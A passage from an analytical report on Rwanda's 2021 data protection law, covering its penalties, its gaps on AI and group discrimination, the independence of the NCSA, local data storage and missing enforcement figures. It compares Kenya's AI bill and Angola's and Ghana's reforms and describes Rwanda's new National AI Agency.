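The 2021 law has two levels of penalty, and reports sometimes confuse them. IAPP's *Rwanda passes data protection bill; Paraguay submits draft law*, a news summary from a privacy professionals' association, gives the penalties as 10 million Rwandan francs or 5 per cent of annual turnover. In the enacted law, those figures apply to the criminal offences.

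The NCSA can impose administrative fines for the nine failures listed in Article 53: failing to keep records, log data operations, register, report changes, renew a certificate, appoint a data protection officer, notify the NCSA of a breach, report on it, or tell the people affected. The general penalty is RWF 2 million to 5 million, or 1 per cent of global turnover, but a separate paragraph sets the fine for companies at 1 per cent of turnover. The lender would owe RWF 20 million for operating without a certificate, while a start-up with a turnover of RWF 50 million would owe RWF 500,000, a quarter of the general minimum.

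Criminal penalties are heavier. Under Article 56, a person who collects, uses or shares personal data "in a way that is contrary to this Law" faces one to three years in prison, a fine of RWF 7 million to 10 million, or both. For sensitive data, the prison term is seven to ten years. A convicted company pays 5 per cent of its annual turnover, which for the lender is RWF 100 million, and a court can also close it. The maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4 per cent of global turnover, but a regulator can impose it without a criminal conviction.

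The nine failures listed in Article 53 do not include a missing impact assessment or a breach of Article 21. The NCSA could add them by regulation. It could also cancel the lender's certificate for breaking the law, after giving 15 working days' notice, and then fine the lender if it carried on without one. A prosecutor could argue that rejecting applicants automatically, outside the three exceptions, is a "use" of data contrary to the law, which would expose the lender to the RWF 100 million fine. That argument is harder to make for a missing assessment, because the lender's use of the data might otherwise be lawful.

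The penalties are uneven. Failing to renew a certificate carries a fixed fine, while an unlawful automated decision carries either no listed administrative fine or a criminal penalty. The rejected applicant can claim compensation in court under Article 65 only if she has suffered "serious damage".

### What the law does not cover

The law does not cover a model that uses no personal data. If a company trained a system to detect crop disease from satellite images that identified nobody, it would not have to register or assess the risks, even if the system's bad advice ruined a harvest. The same applies to properly anonymised data, although re-identifying people is an offence under Article 57. The maximum prison term for that offence is three years in the Kinyarwanda and English texts but five in the French.

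The law is less clear about models that have already been trained. A loan applicant can ask the lender to erase her data once the lender no longer needs it, but the law does not address whether the lender must also retrain a model trained on that data.

The law also does not require anyone to test whether a model works. Articles 15 and 37 require personal data to be accurate, but the lender could meet that requirement and still use a poor model. For example, it might record a market trader's income correctly but score her wrongly because its model was trained on salaried workers in another country, who earn and repay differently. Article 37 does require fair processing, and a careful impact assessment might reveal the problem, but the law sets no error limit and requires no trial before launch. Article 16 requires logs of who collected, viewed or changed data, but not of which version of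 the model produced a score.

The law also gives its rights to individuals, which makes harm to groups hard to address. Suppose the lender's model rejected people from one district of Kigali twice as often as equally reliable borrowers elsewhere. Each applicant could see her own file and find nothing wrong. The pattern would appear only when someone compared thousands of decisions, and no article requires the lender to make that comparison or show it to anyone. The NCSA can inspect the lender's records to check that its processing is lawful, but the law has no rule against a biased pattern of scores.

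Other African countries are extending their data laws to cover some of these issues. Angola is revising its 2011 law to add provisions on automated decisions, credit scoring and algorithmic transparency, according to TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor to regulate AI* (2026). KTA Advocates found no major amendment to Rwanda's data protection law since 2021. The government has instead planned to cover AI in a revision of its separate law on information and communication technology, with ethical guidelines on privacy, transparency and fairness, according to The New Times' *Rwanda set to integrate AI into ICT legal framework*.

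## Whether a data protection law is enough

Much of the criticism concerns the NCSA, the cybersecurity authority that enforces the 2021 law, because strict enforcement could make up for some of the law's gaps and weak enforcement could leave even its clearest articles unused.

### Can the NCSA restrain the state?

ARTICLE 19, an international free-expression organisation, objected to the choice of supervisor in 2021, before the bill became law. It argued that the NCSA lacked independence and had a mandate for cybersecurity, not privacy. It wanted a separate authority for data protection alone. A citizen who suspects a security service of copying her phone records would have to complain to the NCSA, which is under the Office of the President and gathers security intelligence itself. The NCSA's chief executive, David Kanamugire, is a colonel, according to Nzabonimpa in *Irembo receives data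 controller, processor registration certificates*.

ARTICLE 19 also wanted exemptions for journalism, academic work and the arts, and the bill had none. It warned that reporters would have to register with the NCSA and describe the data they held, which could expose confidential sources, and that a court could close a news organisation for an offence.

Parliament kept most of what ARTICLE 19 opposed, including the NCSA's role as supervisor, the duty to register and the courts' power to close a convicted company. The enacted law's lists of lawful grounds do not mention journalism. A newspaper could claim a legitimate interest in publishing ordinary personal data, but political opinions and criminal records are sensitive data, with fewer lawful grounds and heavier penalties. A reporter who revealed a mayor's old conviction without the mayor's consent would have little in those lists to rely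 on.

The digital rights organisation CIPESA and the Pan African Lawyers Union called the law a positive step in the *Joint Stakeholder Submission to the Fourth Cycle of the Universal Periodic Review* (2025), written for a United Nations review of Rwanda's human rights record. But they warned that the authorities could use Article 56, the general offence of unlawful processing, against journalists, online activists and their sources, though they cited no such prosecution. They also described the law as weak on judicial oversight, redress and openness about government surveillance, and asked Rwanda to protect the NCSA from executive interference.

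The submission mentions allegations that Pegasus spyware was used to target Carine Kanimba, whose father, Paul Rusesabagina, is a well-known critic of the government. The government has denied using Pegasus. The allegations illustrate the kind of case an independent supervisor might face. They date from July 2021, three months before the law took effect, so they are not evidence of how the NCSA has handled such a case.

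ARTICLE 19 did not repeat its criticism of the NCSA in its later *Statement on the Human Rights Situation in Rwanda* (2026), delivered to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights in May. It acknowledged Rwanda's efforts on data protection, but said that civic space was still deteriorating and asked for an independent body to hear complaints about access to public information. The speech was short and focused on other subjects, so leaving out the NCSA does not amount to withdrawing the objection.

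The best argument for choosing the NCSA is that it already existed. Rwanda had a data protection office less than six months after its law came into force. Lesotho, by contrast, passed a data protection act in 2011 and still has no commission to enforce it, according to Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* (2026). South Africa's regulator, one of the best resourced on the continent, has reported that it is short of money and has difficulty keeping skilled staff.

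Public bodies do register with that office. The trade ministry, MINICOM, reports that it and four affiliated agencies hold NCSA certificates, and The New Times reported that the Rwanda Social Security Board received one in August 2023. But registration is one of the easier duties to meet, and none of these bodies is a security service. Neither Ingabire's ministry nor the NCSA appears to have answered the critics publicly. The most convincing answer would be a published NCSA decision against a powerful public body, such as the police.

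### Local storage and foreign computers

Ingabire has argued that data should be able to cross borders, yet the law requires companies to keep personal data in Rwanda unless the NCSA lets them store it elsewhere. The two positions are compatible if the NCSA grants permission readily. If it does not, the storage rule could hold back AI in particular, because Rwanda relies on models developed abroad, such as ChatGPT (Cenfri, *AI readiness starts with data capability*, 2026).

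Suppose a start-up in Kigali builds an app that answers health questions by sending them to a model on American servers. When a patient types in her name and symptoms, sensitive data leave the country. Dark Reading, a cybersecurity news site, interprets the law as banning transfers to third parties without the NCSA's authorisation. An adviser at the consultancy Andersen takes a similar view in allAfrica's *Why 2026 Is the Year of Accountability for Data Controllers and Processors* (2026). On that strict reading, the start-up needs approval for the transfer, and also a storage certificate if the model's owner keeps the messages. The app could remove names first, though a detailed medical history can still identify someone in a small village. The start-up could also run a model on servers in Rwanda, but Ingabire lists insufficient computing infrastructure among the country's main problems with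 AI.

The strongest argument for local storage is that it makes the law easier to enforce. NCSA inspectors can visit a server in Kigali, and a Rwandan court can order its owner to delete files. If the server were in Virginia, both would probably need help from American authorities.

Mercy King'Ori leads the Africa office of the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy research organisation. In TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* (2026), she defends a narrower kind of data sovereignty, in which governments identify "certain forms of data that should remain within borders for legal reasons". Rwanda's rule is much broader and covers a shop's mailing list as well as a hospital's records.

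Other African countries have narrowed such rules. TechCabal reports that Algeria adopted a law in July 2025 that classifies data and has two regimes for transfers. Seychelles allows transfers if the data will have adequate protection or recognised safeguards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa's Data Protection Reforms*. Rwanda already sorts government data into four classes, so it could classify private data too and require local storage only for the most sensitive.

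If the NCSA approves nearly all requests within days, the rule is mostly paperwork, but a wait of several months could put a small company out of business. The authority does not appear to have published how many requests it receives or refuses, or how long it takes to decide. Trade commitments may add some pressure for change. TechCabal reports that the digital trade protocol of the African free trade agreement gives countries five years after ratification to align their laws with a common standard.

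### The missing enforcement figures

The transition period ended on 15 October 2023, so the NCSA has had more than three years to enforce the law in full. It does not appear to have published totals for registrations, complaints, inspections or fines in that time, although DataGuidance reports that it gave its data protection office the tasks of registering organisations and investigating complaints, among others, at the launch. Outsiders cannot easily count the registered organisations because Article 36, reproduced online by Arxia, lets the NCSA decide how people with "justified reasons" may consult the register.

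The consultancy PwC described "a real surge" in registrations in June 2026 and said that most organisations had registered, but gave no number. The Andersen adviser describes an awareness campaign from 2022 to 2024, followed by training for more than 100 data protection officers in public bodies and workshops for pharmacists and local governments. The adviser announces a new era of enforcement but names no organisation that the NCSA has inspected or fined, and considers damage to a company's reputation the main risk of breaking the law. A compliance adviser has good reason to mention fines, so the omission suggests that there have been few, or that the NCSA has kept them private.

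Starting with education is reasonable for a law that places duties on even the smallest firms. But without figures, nobody outside the NCSA can tell whether companies are complying or the regulator is inactive.

Some of Rwanda's neighbours publish more. Kenya's regulator reported 9,061 complaints and 184 compensation orders since the country's 2019 data protection act, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). That is only about one order for every 49 complaints, which is not obviously a success, but the figures at least let Kenyans ask why there are so few orders. Tanzania's commission has announced more than 9,000 registrations, according to IPP Media's *Over 9,000 entities register with personal data authority*.

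Regulators elsewhere have also publicised individual penalties. TechCabal reports that Nigeria fined the pay-television company MultiChoice 766 million naira, about $500,000, in July 2025 for unlawful transfers and intrusive processing. Kenya fined a school about $35,000 in 2023 for publishing pictures of children without their parents' consent. These cases show other organisations which practices the regulator will punish.

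King'Ori says African regulators have struggled mainly with capacity, because most are still young. Cenfri proposes giving some of the work to sector regulators, which already know the businesses involved. In South Africa, for example, associations of banks and credit bureaus drafted codes of conduct that the national data regulator issued. In Rwanda, the central bank could write detailed rules for credit scoring under the NCSA's oversight. That would bring in financial expertise and reduce the NCSA's workload, but it would not address state surveillance.

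An annual report from the NCSA would settle much of this dispute at little cost. It would need to count cases against public bodies separately from cases against companies, because a high total could consist entirely of cases against companies.

### Regulating AI through data law

Enforcing Rwanda's 2021 data protection law cannot make up for rules it lacks. For the same reason, some African governments are adding AI rules to their data laws, while Kenya is considering a separate AI law.

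The Future of Privacy Forum's study covers reforms in Nigeria, Kenya, Angola, Ghana, Mauritius, Botswana and Seychelles, but not Rwanda. In the study, only the proposals from Angola and Ghana directly address AI. Kenya's reforms, for instance, mostly concern enforcement procedures. TechCabal, which dates the study to March 2026, presents it as evidence of "backdoor" AI regulation across the continent, but the study does not use that word and its evidence is narrower.

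Angola's draft, published for consultation in March 2025, goes well beyond Rwanda's law. A lender that made decisions from credit data would have to explain its algorithm and criteria. People could challenge an AI system's decisions and demand that a human take part in them. Organisations would also need data practices that prevent discrimination, which could cover patterns of discrimination that no single applicant can see. Ghana's 2025 bill would make automated decisions explainable, open to challenge and subject to human oversight.

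Rwanda's provision on automated decisions is typical of Africa. According to the IAPP, 35 of the 39 African countries with data protection laws recognise a right not to be subject to such decisions.

A determined regulator can still do a lot with an ordinary data protection law. The Future of Privacy Forum describes how Senegal's authority rejected an application to use facial recognition at work and told the employer to find a less intrusive way to record attendance. The authority did not need an AI law to do this, which supports Ingabire's view of data protection as a foundation for AI governance. The NCSA could make similar decisions if it wanted to.

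Discrimination is harder to tackle with a data protection law. TechCabal cites a July 2025 audit of ten credit-scoring algorithms in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa that found consistent bias against small businesses led by women. One Nigerian lender's loan approval rate was 23 per cent lower for women, although their repayment record was 17 per cent better. Rwanda's law would not require a lender to look for such a pattern.

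Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, introduced in the Senate on 19 February 2026, would deal with AI systems directly. According to EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), an independent AI commissioner would classify systems by risk. Anyone providing or deploying a high-risk system would have to:

- assess the risks, including those to human rights, before deployment
- provide human oversight and make decisions traceable and explainable
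- keep records of training data, outputs and performance for at least five years
- report on compliance every year.

EY expects agriculture to be among the high-risk sectors. If so, the bill would probably cover a crop-disease model that uses no personal data, which Rwanda's data law does not cover.

The bill also builds on Kenya's data protection act. When an automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects, providers and deployers would have to respect the act's safeguards, including the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. This is good evidence for Ingabire's ordering, because those rights already exist in Kenyan law. If Rwanda copied the clause, it would have to create the right to human intervention first.

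The Kenyan approach has its own weaknesses. EY notes that the bill leaves the detailed definition of high-risk systems to later regulations. It would also create another office in a region where data regulators are already short of staff. The bill was still a proposal in June 2026.

### Revising the ICT law

In 2025, Rwanda announced a plan to introduce binding AI rules by revising its 2016 law on information and communication technology. Fiacre Mushimire Niyigena, an official at Ingabire's ministry, told The New Times that the existing law had not kept pace with technology and did not fully cover AI. The revised law would contain transparency requirements and accountability mechanisms. It would also redefine the roles of several regulators, including the NCSA and the central bank, so it could be used to divide up supervision as Cenfri suggests.

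The 2016 law took eight years from proposal to approval. Niyigena said a dedicated task force would make this revision faster, but no bill appears to be public yet.

Niyigena was criticising the ICT law, so he was not admitting that the data law had failed. But the plan shows that the ministry thinks AI needs binding rules beyond those on personal data. This fits Ingabire's view of data law as a foundation for AI governance.

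### The National AI Agency

On 8 June 2026 the Cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency to accelerate AI development, adoption, investment and governance (Nkurunziza, 2026, *Rwanda's AI Ambition Takes Shape as Cabinet Approves New Agency*). Its mandate includes government services, research, skills, industry, and ethics and safety. Ingabire told The New Times that several institutions were doing important work on AI but none had "a single mandate to drive AI transformation at national scale". C4IR Rwanda will continue alongside the agency.

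Ingabire named five problems for the agency to address: slow implementation, limited access to AI-ready data, too little computing infrastructure, difficulty attracting talent, and a need for more investment. All five are obstacles to building and using AI, and none concerns what happens to people whom an AI system treats unfairly.

The shortage of data is hard to reconcile with the argument that Rwanda has already laid its data foundation. Nearly five years after the data protection law, Ingabire still listed access to suitable data among the country's main difficulties. A privacy law can set the terms on which a clinic shares patient records, but it cannot digitise paper files or correct errors in them. Rwanda adopted its data sharing policy only in 2025, so it is too early to say the policy has failed.

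In the same interview, Ingabire listed the data law and the data sharing policy among the preparations for the agency, along with the AI policy, infrastructure and training. "But readiness is not the same as delivery," she said. *Rwanda's AI Agency Is Timely, but Delivery Will Matter Most* (2026), a New Times editorial republished by allAfrica, similarly calls the agency "a logical next step".

Both accounts are retrospective and date from 2026, however, and neither shows that the government planned this order from the start. The 2023 policy proposed only an office inside the ministry. Ingabire's complaint about scattered responsibilities suggests that the agency is at least partly a response to problems that arose along the way.

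Ingabire has also described the strategy as putting skills first. Nkurunziza reports that at the launch of the AI policy she called its emphasis on skills "very intentional". In an opinion piece in allAfrica, Moses Mugisha connects that emphasis with regulation, because one of the policy's five ethical principles, explicability, requires regulators to understand how an AI system works. On this view, the NCSA needs people who can examine a credit model as much as it needs a better law.

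On 27 October 2026 Kagame appointed three of the agency's senior officials, according to allAfrica. Olivier Twagirayezu, who had directed the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, became chief operations officer. Jessica Ingabire, a former analyst in the Office of the President, became chief delivery officer, and Robert Kayinamura took charge of strategy and partnerships. None of the three titles refers to ethics or safety. The agency may still hire ethics and safety specialists, but its published mandate mentions no power to inspect AI systems or fine their owners. It may also have a conflict of interest, because it has to spread AI quickly and might be reluctant to stop a project that its own safety staff consider dangerous.

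Start-ups mostly want the new agency to help them grow. In August 2026, young Rwandan companies called for better infrastructure and more opportunities in the private sector, according to allAfrica. Samuel Mizero, the founder of UMVA AI, which gives young programmers access to AI coding tools, welcomed the agency as timely.

The agency therefore continues Ingabire's sequence as a plan for building AI, but nothing announced so far would close the gaps in people's legal protection. Closing them is left to the revised ICT law, which would have to give people human review of important automated decisions, require tests for errors and discrimination, and cover harmful systems that use no personal data. The law would also need a supervisor that can act against the government.
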